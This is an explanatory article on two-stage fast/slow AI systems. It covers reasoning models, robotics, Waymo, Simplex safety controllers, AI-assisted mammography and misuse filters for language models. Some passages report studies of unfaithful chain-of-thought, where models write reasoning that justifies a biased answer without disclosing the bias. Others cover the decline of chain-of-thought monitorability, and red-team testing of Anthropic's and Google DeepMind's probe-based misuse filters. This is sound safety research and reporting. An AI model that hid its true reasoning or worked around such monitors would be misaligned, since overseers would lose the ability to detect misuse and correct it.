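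Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. The best clue was how long the students studied, and models that reasoned only briefly mostly relied on it. When the models reasoned for longer, they gave more weight to plausible but less informative facts, such as sleep and stress. Showing them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues chose tasks that they expected to cause trouble, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, and all their models date from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning still brings large gains on most maths and programming problems. But support tickets are more like their examples than like olympiad problems. A ticket often contains an order number, a complaint about last year's service and the customer's own theory of what went wrong, and a model that reasons for long enough may use all of them, even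 the irrelevant ones.

### Defending the first guess

Written reasoning can also look like a correction when it only defends the first answer. Psychologists first noticed this in people. When Wason and Evans asked participants in the card puzzle to explain their choices, they gave logical-sounding reasons for whichever cards the wording had led them to pick. Their explanations made sense when the choice happened to be right, but participants were no less confident when it was wrong.

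In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's written reasoning can support a biased answer instead of correcting it. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. On new questions, the models leaned towards A even when it was wrong, and wrote out reasoning that supported it. The reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent.

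Training a model to reason seems to make it much less likely to justify contradictory answers, at least on simple comparisons. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, from 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Some models answered yes both times, or no both times, and gave an argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself systematically on 13 percent of the question pairs. Among newer models, the rate was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

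The theory-of-mind tests suggest that slow reasoning can fall back on a shortcut when a model has a list of answers to choose from. The HiToM test offers up to 15 possible locations. Gong and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they often tried to justify one of the listed locations instead of following the story to its end. When the list was removed, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9 to 69.1 percent, and Qwen3-8B's with thinking rose from 48.1 to 62.9 percent. Qwen3-8B's accuracy without thinking fell from 55.7 to 51.0 percent, so the list had been helping its quick answers. The output limit could account for some of the improvement here too, since a model that considers 15 locations writes more and is more likely to reach the limit.

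Hiding the options until the model had finished thinking also helped on HiToM, where the story determines the answer, but not on the other two tests. A model asked why one child smiles at another can reach a reasonable explanation that isn't among the four options, and then has to pick one that doesn't match its reasoning.

In a cascade, it is risky to show the slow model the fast model's answer, because the slow model may take it as a first guess and justify it. The answer can also be a distraction. In the SOFAI experiments with graph colouring, failed attempts made the reasoning model perform worse. A support desk can test for this by sending the slow model each of a set of old tickets twice, once with the correct queue as the classifier's suggestion and once with a wrong one. If the model often accepts both suggestions, it should see the tickets without any.

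### Guessing at high effort

Slow models are also poor judges of what they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science and other fields. A model may decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, reports a "hallucination rate", defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as

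wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this rate is the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partly correct one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

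The benchmark's overall score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. With that score and one of the other figures, it is possible to work out roughly how often a model misleads its user:

| Model and effort | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5% |
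| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 50–60% | 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly by a wide margin, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Which is better as a slow component depends on what happens to the questions a model declines. Gemini's tendency to decline is very useful if a person takes over those questions, but Claude's additional correct answers may matter more if nobody does. A low rate of wrong answers doesn't show that a model has much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8 percent.

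More reasoning effort doesn't stop models from guessing. Going from high to maximum effort raised Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy from 77 to 79 percent, but its scores imply about the same hallucination rate at both settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high. Thinking longer can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it can produce a plausible guess. For these questions, the slow component needs a source to search and its own gate that sends a question to a person when it can't find the answer.

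### A moving boundary

The mistakes that a fast component makes also change from one generation of models to the next, because models can do more and more without writing out any reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI link this ability to perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. If s is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text, then

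perplexity = e^s

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang, Low and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation. The post also points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Such a model does more of its work before it writes anything, so an answer without written reasoning may still have taken a good deal of computation.

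Perplexity will probably keep falling because developers work to lower it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, and published the company's own figures so that developers could compare models and agree on safety standards. The OpenAI researchers and draganover are mainly concerned about oversight, because nobody can read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. A support desk would have a smaller version of this problem if staff wanted to know why a ticket had gone to the wrong queue.

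The change also makes old thresholds out of date. In the earlier example of a $2 mistake, escalating the ticket saved an expected 14 cents for 5 cents of computation. If a new fast model is right 95 percent of the time on such tickets instead of 90, and the slow one hasn't improved, the saving falls to 4 cents. That is less than the computation costs, so the fast model should handle the ticket. If the company kept a gate tuned on the old model, or a rule that always escalates that type of ticket, it would keep paying for slow reasoning that costs more than it saves.

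## What if there is no time to stop and think?

Slow reasoning is harder to use in traffic than on a support ticket, because traffic changes while the model reasons. When a system has to act continuously, the fast component keeps acting while the slow one reasons, and the slow answer may arrive after the situation it was meant for has passed. A car moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels 135 metres while the slow component reasons for nine seconds.

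In the expected-gain rule, the slow component's chance of being right then depends on the delay, d:

[q(d) − p]L > c

Suppose the slow component would be right 95 percent of the time if it answered at once, but its accuracy falls by 5 percentage points for every second it takes. If the fast component is right 80 percent of the time, the two are equally accurate after three seconds. After that, following the slow answer is worse than following the fast one, even ignoring the computation it uses. A weaker model that answers in one second can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that takes five.

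Engineers use four main designs for such systems:

| Design | When the second component runs | What acts in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate | Constantly, but less often than the fast one | The fast component, using the latest slow output |
| Parallel | Constantly, on one long problem | The fast component, reading the unfinished reasoning |
| Event-triggered | When something goes wrong or progress stops | The fast component, or an earlier plan |
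| Simplex | When a monitor finds the system close to a safety limit | Nothing, because the second component takes over at once |

### Two parts at fixed rates

*GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that controls humanoid robots. Its slow part is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images), which processes the camera picture and the instruction 10 times a second. The fast part combines the latest slow output with the current state of the robot's body and produces 120 motor commands a second. It generates these in chunks of 16, starting from random numbers and refining them in four steps. Generating a chunk takes 64 milliseconds and carrying it out takes 133, so the next chunk can be ready before the current one runs out.

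This design has no gate that could misclassify a hard case. But its slow part would count as the fast one in most other systems. It has only a tenth of a second, which is too little for written reasoning. It runs once and passes on the activations from its twelfth layer, because the researchers found that using a middle layer gave faster responses and a higher success rate than using the last one.

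On a real robot, the model scored 11.5 out of 15 on a task that required passing an object from one hand to the other, where a correct grasp earned half a point if the object didn't end up in the right place. It scored 11 out of 15 at putting unfamiliar objects into an unfamiliar container. With so few trials, a score of 11 is compatible with a true success rate between about 45 and 92 percent. The scores measure the whole model, so they don't show how much the two speeds contribute.

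Waymo's robotaxis have a similar division. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part combines camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions, while a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets rare scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the fast part may detect nothing in the way, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around.

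Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car. Waymo's description doesn't give the rate at which the fast or slow part of its system runs. The company reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, but that figure is for the whole system, including its maps, sensors and safety checks.

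### Reading unfinished reasoning

A slow part that needs minutes can't keep to a fixed rate of 10 times a second. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, let it run for as long as it likes and give the fast part access to its notes. Their system, AgileThinker, uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a planner and DeepSeek-V3 as the fast model. It works as follows:

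1. The planner takes a snapshot of the game and starts reasoning about a sequence of moves. It continues while the game advances.
2. Towards the end of each game step, the fast model receives the current position and whatever the planner has written so far.
3. The fast model chooses one move. Its prompt warns that the planner's advice may be out of date.
4. The game advances. If no valid move has arrived, the player makes a default move, such as carrying on in the same direction.

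The researchers used three games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear, and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens, so that the results wouldn't depend on the hardware. These are the average scores at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Tokens per game step | Fast model alone | Planner alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
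| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

With plenty of time, the planner on its own did best. Under time pressure it failed because it followed plans for a position that no longer existed. In one snake game, it correctly worked out that eating the nearest apple would lead to a trap, but the snake had moved on by then and hit a wall. AgileThinker's fast model could read the same warning in the planner's unfinished text and apply it to the current position.

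The benefit can disappear when there is very little time. In the snake game at 4,000 tokens per step, the fast model scored 0.48 alone and AgileThinker scored 0.42. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles and the games at their hardest, AgileThinker averaged 0.55 at 8,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.42 for the fast mode. At 4,000 tokens, AgileThinker averaged 0.39 and the fast mode still averaged 0.42. The slow model's advice is probably too old and incomplete by then to justify the time the fast model spends reading it.

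The "real-time" games were also slow. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test by the clock, the games advanced only once every six minutes, because DeepSeek's service needed about 0.047 seconds per token. That gave the model time to write about 8,000 tokens between steps. AgileThinker then scored 0.88 on the road game, against 0.24 for the fast model, and its lead was smaller in the other two games. To fit 8,000 tokens into half a second, a model would have to write 16,000 tokens a second. The experiment is good evidence for sharing unfinished reasoning when the world changes slowly, but it provides little evidence about driving.

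When the two models had to share limited computing capacity, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 on the road game and from 0.92 to 0.85 on the cooking game, still well above either model alone. A bigger obstacle for many companies is that the leading commercial providers don't reveal their models' full reasoning, so with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fast model could see only the planner's finished answers. On the road game at 4,000 tokens per step, this combination scored 0.26, against 0.12 for the fast model alone and 0.05 for the planner alone.

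### Thinking when something goes wrong

An event-triggered system saves computation by leaving the slow part idle until it is needed. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SwiftSage*, built an early example for ScienceWorld's simulated science experiments. The fast part was a language model with 770 million parameters that had learned to imitate successful runs. It chose every action until one of four things happened:

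- Five steps in a row had brought no reward.
- The action it proposed was impossible in the current situation.
- The action was critical, such as giving the final answer to an experiment.
- The result of an action was unexpected, such as a stove that turned out to be broken.

The system then called GPT-4, which listed the objects and subgoals still needed, looked for mistakes, and turned the next subgoal into a list of about five actions. When the agent had worked through the list, the fast part took over again.

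SwiftSage scored an average of 84.7 out of 100, while the fast part alone scored 49.2. Three agents that called GPT-4 for every action scored between 33.8 and 45.3. Because one call produced several actions, SwiftSage used 757 GPT-4 tokens per action, compared with 1,856 to 2,983 for those three agents.

These triggers don't need a confidence score, so they can catch a mistake the fast part makes with full confidence, provided the mistake has a visible effect. However, the first trigger relies on the simulator supplying a score after every action, and a household robot wouldn't have that score. ScienceWorld also pauses while GPT-4 generates its answer, so the results don't show what happens when the slow answer is late.

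### Doom doesn't wait

Bailo tested event-triggered thinking by having the decision models from the offline escalation tests play Doom live, without pausing the game. Every half second, the fast model took about 29 milliseconds to choose a command, such as attacking, collecting an item or exploring. When a gate detected any of five signals, it triggered a vision-language model, Qwen3.6 with reasoning. The signals were low confidence three times in a row, hardly any movement for five seconds, several failed commands, the same command repeated for 15 seconds, and no new ground covered for 15 seconds.

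The fast model kept playing while Qwen3.6 reasoned. Qwen3.6's command then replaced the fast model's choices. In most versions, the player followed the command until it succeeded or became impossible, the player suddenly lost a lot of health, or 45 seconds had passed. As a control, one version kept the gate but replaced Qwen3.6 with a fixed rule to explore.

Bailo played 33 games of three minutes each, and none reached the exit. The main versions had these averages per game, where "area" is the number of map squares visited and the last column is the share of decisions that followed a plan:

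| Version | Area | Doors opened | Deaths | Guided by a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, typed-decisions version, alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 | – |
| with reasoner, no commitment | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 7% |
| with reasoner, committed plans | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 26% |
| with fixed "explore" rule | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 77% |
| Laya, base version, alone | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| with reasoner, committed plans | 66 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 32% |
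| with fixed "explore" rule | 81 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 79% |

The fixed rule covered at least as much ground as the reasoner, so most of the benefit seems to come from committing to exploration rather than from the content of the reasoning. The benefit was small for the first model, which visited 77 squares without help. The base version of Laya had the best confidence scores in the offline tests, but when it played alone it stood still for all three games. It moved when given a plan by either the rule or the reasoner.

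The player died more often with the rule than with the reasoner. But the rule controlled about three times as many decisions, so the player may have spent more time walking into places with enemies.

Each version played only three games, from the same three starting seeds. As with the three data-leak reports, three independent games without reaching the exit are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent. The first model's deaths split eight to four in total. If deaths were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 39 percent of the time. The base model's deaths split eleven to two, which would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time, but even that is weak evidence because a player can die several times at the same dangerous corner in one game. Bailo therefore reports how the players behaved and draws no conclusions about success rates.

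The delays are better established. In the committed versions whose prompt included general advice about Doom, a thought took a median of 9 to 29 seconds, so each plan started from information that was already that old. The reasoner was busy for 38 to 70 percent of the game. The slowest version received a text description but no picture, and more than half of its thoughts exceeded the 4,000-token limit.

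More time would not have fixed the most common failure. In the three versions that differed only in which signals opened the gate, 25 plans failed, all because of a closed door. The program suggested opening it, but the reasoner did so only once. In 17 of the 25 cases, the reasoner assumed the door needed a key, because the advice in its prompt mentioned that some doors do. The game's description of the scene reported whether a door was closed but not whether it was locked, so it could not correct this assumption. Without the advice, the reasoner no longer assumed that doors needed keys, but it went back to collecting items, as the fast models tended to do.

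### When the slow component is a person

Waymo's cars also have a slow component that is triggered by events: a car that is unsure can send a question to a human agent in a remote office. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and had its red lights flashing. According to the preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The car had been right to stop, and escalating the question led it to make a mistake.

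Senator Markey's office questioned seven operators of self-driving vehicles and notes that all of them said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote agent. The office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. None of the companies disclosed how often people step in to help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the escalation rate or how often the human's answer is better than the car's.

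The remote agents also have limited capacity. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* reports about 70 agents on duty in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If each question took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 140 a minute, or one from each car about every 21 minutes. That may be ample on a normal day, when cars get into difficulty at different times and places.

Asking a person for help is not enough when one event confuses many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, which they treat as four-way stops. But some cars requested confirmation first, and the requests arrived faster than people could answer them. The waiting cars added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.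 The company has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively, which in effect lowers the escalation rate for such cases. An engineer who plans capacity from the average escalation rate will miss this problem, because cases that need slow thinking often arrive at the same time.

### Handing over to something simpler

If a pedestrian steps into the road, neither a reasoning model nor a person has time to respond. In such cases, the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally developed to test new controllers safely, hands control to a simpler component rather than one that reasons more. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

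Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply that architecture to neural networks. The network controls the machine by default. A monitor constantly checks the machine's state and, if it becomes dangerous, switches control to a simple, safe controller, which may only stop the machine. When the danger has passed, the monitor gives control back to the network. Switching back and forth too readily can make a machine unstable, so engineers often require a wider safety margin for returning to the network than for leaving it.

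The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still succeed. For a car that approaches an obstacle at speed v, whose brakes slow it by a and take a time t to respond, the last safe moment to switch is when the remaining distance is

vt + v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second, with a = 6 metres per second squared and t = 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is 3 + 18.75, or about 22 metres. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 20 metres away before switching to the safe controller, the car hits it at about 16 km/h. If the monitor switches at 40 metres, the car is safe but will often brake unnecessarily. For more complicated machines, engineers calculate the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to recover, or compute all the states the machine could reach in the next moment and check that none is dangerous.

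According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to be simple enough to verify and able to keep the system safe, so it doesn't have to match the network's abilities. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, whose whole safe controller is one preset manoeuvre that rolls the wings and pulls up. This controller would be hopeless at flying the mission, but it almost never makes the errors that destroy the aircraft, which are the only ones that matter at that moment under the expected-gain rule.

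Nesti and colleagues tested their version on a balancing pendulum and a small rover with a camera and lidar. In both tests, the switch kept the network's faults from causing failures. They run the monitor and safe controller separately from the neural network on the same chip, so the safe controller can also take over if the network's answer is late. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, shielded a mobile robot's controller in this way. The controller was a network trained to imitate examples, and the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. Their system chooses among several safe controllers according to the situation. This enlarges the set of states from which one of them can recover, so the network can stay in control for longer.

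Some backup controllers are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification. The backup controller proposes a way out, and the system carries out the main controller's next command only if a safe way out would still exist afterwards. Otherwise, the system follows the last way out that passed the check. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, this provably prevented collisions even though both controllers were neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

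Waymo's cars also have an independent layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks dangerous ones. Unlike the classic Simplex monitor, this layer itself uses AI, so its reliability is established more by testing than by proof. A monitor can easily measure the distance to an obstacle, but it is harder to tell whether a bus is loading children, and the car in Austin had to refer that kind of question to a person.

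Simplex works best when the machine can reach a safe state quickly. A rover can stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves so they wouldn't get in the way of emergency vehicles.

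## How do two-stage checks perform in high-stakes use?

Breast-cancer screening and misuse filters for language models can both check every case quickly, then examine the suspicious ones more slowly. In the best-tested examples, this has saved a lot of work without any sign of more missed cases. But misses are hard to count, because a case that passes the first stage may never be checked again. Cancer and misuse are also so rare among the cases screened that most of what the first stage flags is harmless.

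### Most flags are false alarms

Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real problem. The first stage flags 95 percent of the real problems (its sensitivity) and 5 percent of the harmless cases (its false-alarm rate). In 100,000 cases, it flags 95 of the 100 real problems and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of the 5,090 flags are real, or about 1 in 54. If b is the share of cases that are real problems, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

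share of flags that are real = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

Perfect sensitivity would only improve this to 1 in 51, while halving the false-alarm rate would improve it to 1 in 27.

A screen like this works well as a first stage because it leaves only 5 percent of the cases for the second stage to examine, but it would be useless for final verdicts. If the second stage has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first stage's, it confirms about 90 of the 95 real problems and 250 of the false alarms, so about one in four of the remaining flags is real.

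However, the system misses ten real problems instead of five. Both stages must flag a case for it to count as a problem, so the sensitivities multiply (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90). The second stage can remove false alarms, but it never receives the five problems that the first stage missed. Engineers therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms. Those five problems are also hard to find afterwards, since only one in 19,000 of the cases that the first stage cleared is a real problem.

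### One radiologist or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether an AI risk score could decide which mammograms need both radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

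In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara's makers had set the scale to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but only 7.2 percent scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas. They always decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

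| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 29 percent more cancers in the AI group (confidence interval 9 to 51 percent), with almost the same number of false positives, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. At 50 readings an hour, that saves them about 970 hours.

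MASAI was more cautious than an ordinary two-stage check, because a radiologist still read every mammogram with a low score. An interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how much those readings contributed among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Rate |
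|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in 5,077 |

If nobody had read the mammograms that scored below 10, the programme would have missed 36 of the 244 cancers, or 15 percent. If nobody had read those that scored 1 to 7, it would have missed six cancers and saved about 100 hours of reading for each missed cancer. A health service could use the expected-gain rule to weigh the hours saved against the cancers missed. But these figures include only cancers that somebody noticed. If a low score made radiologists look less carefully, they would have overlooked some cancers, and the low-score group would seem safer than it was.

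### Cancers that appear between screenings

Doctors don't take biopsies from women whose mammograms look normal, so a cancer that everyone overlooks is missing from the results at first. It may be found months later, when the woman notices a lump. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if the woman has had her final screening. Interval cancers are the best available measure of the cancers that screening missed, whether because the AI scored them too low or because a radiologist dismissed them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that they also matter because they are typically more aggressive.

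*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and they narrowly could. The result is also compatible with no difference, so it doesn't prove that AI support prevents interval cancers.

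Interval cancers also make it possible to estimate sensitivity, as the share of all known cancers that screening found:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%  and  262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of this improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how doctors use AI, notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) nor deaths. It is somewhat reassuring that the AI group had no more low-grade tumours of the kind most likely to be harmless, and fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48).

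Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so not every one is a screening mistake. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. The AI can pick out some interval cancers early. AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers at screening* describes Norwegian data in which the same version of Transpara had given 39 percent of interval cancers a score of 10 at the previous screening. The other 61 percent had scored lower, so a lower score does not rule out an interval cancer.

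MASAI used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and one team of mostly experienced radiologists, so a threshold that works there may not work elsewhere. Researchers who ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites had to set its threshold again because of a distribution shift, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026).

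### Screening exchanges with a language model

Anthropic uses a two-stage filter to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works. The first stage is a probe on Claude's activations, which scores the exchange while Claude writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange too. The final score combines the two:

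z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The probe saves so much computation because it replaces a first stage that runs on every exchange. In an earlier version, that stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10 percent of exchanges. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it checks, that system averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, most of it for the first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates only 5.5 percent of exchanges, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much.

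The two-stage system uses about 40 times less compute than running Anthropic's older classifier on every exchange. A newer, better-optimised classifier accounts for roughly a threefold reduction, and the two-stage design accounts for most of the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the filter on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. The second stage therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. False alarms made up at most 0.05 percent of the traffic, and presumably less, since some of the refusals would have been justified.

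People may try to trick such a screen, so Anthropic had testers spend about 1,700 hours trying. In roughly 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning a way to get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers had found five such weaknesses in the earlier two-stage version, in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, one or two would be expected in the new version, so the results don't show that it is harder to defeat. They do suggest that it is about as strong while using an eighth of the computation.

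Google DeepMind built a similar filter to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The filter, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), accepts requests with a low probe score, flags those with a high score, and sends those in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A version that sent about 8 percent of requests to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers estimate that a two-stage filter can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped.

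"Error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but a filter with a lower error may still miss more attacks. The researchers' chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short requests, compared with 0.3 percent for Flash. It wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 14.1 percent for Flash. Across five sets of harmful requests, the probe missed between 2 and 42 percent and Flash between 6 and 21 percent.

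The probe would raise too many false alarms without a second stage. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the probe missed 9 percent of attacks, as it did on short requests, it would flag about 77 harmless requests for every real attack.

These probes can also fail on unfamiliar input. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 14 percent of harmful short prompts but 99 percent of harmful long ones. Kramár and colleagues reduced the miss rate on long prompts to 3 percent by changing how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens. In a cascade that accepts every request with a low score, the simple probe would have let nearly all of those long prompts through, however good the second stage was.

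### What checks the cases that pass?

| | MASAI | Anthropic's filter | Google DeepMind's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sent to the second stage | 7.2% | 5.5% | about 8% |
| Further check on low scores | One radiologist | None | None |
| How misses come to light | Interval cancers | Attempts by testers | Labelled test requests |

For safety, MASAI keeps at least one reader for every mammogram, so it can save at most about half of its readings, and it already saves 44 percent. The language-model filters save far more because nothing else checks what their probes let through, but this means the probes must miss very little.

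The filters' misses are also harder to count. A missed cancer often becomes apparent within two years, but someone who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it. Testers can show how hard a filter is to defeat, but not how much real misuse gets past it.

A developer could learn more by running the second classifier on a random sample of the exchanges the probe passed. A 1 percent sample would add only about a sixth to the second stage's workload. The classifier should catch some of the probe's misses, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's errors were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers. It wouldn't catch harmful exchanges that both miss, so people would also have to check some exchanges by hand. With so few real harmful exchanges, even a large sample might contain none.

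### Do second readers follow the first score?

A second check adds most when its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Hernström and colleagues deliberately gave up some of that independence in the MASAI trial. They wanted the AI scores to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more reluctant to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high scores. When two radiologists read a mammogram, the second could also see the first one's verdict, which is normal practice in the region.

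The radiologists didn't always follow high scores. They were told to recall women in the top 1 percent or so of risk unless the finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9 percent of them. Reliance on low scores is harder to detect because it produces missed cancers instead of false alarms. The number of interval cancers didn't rise overall, but radiologists could have missed more low-scoring cancers while catching more high-scoring ones. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is now running the AI on the comparison group's mammograms to find out.

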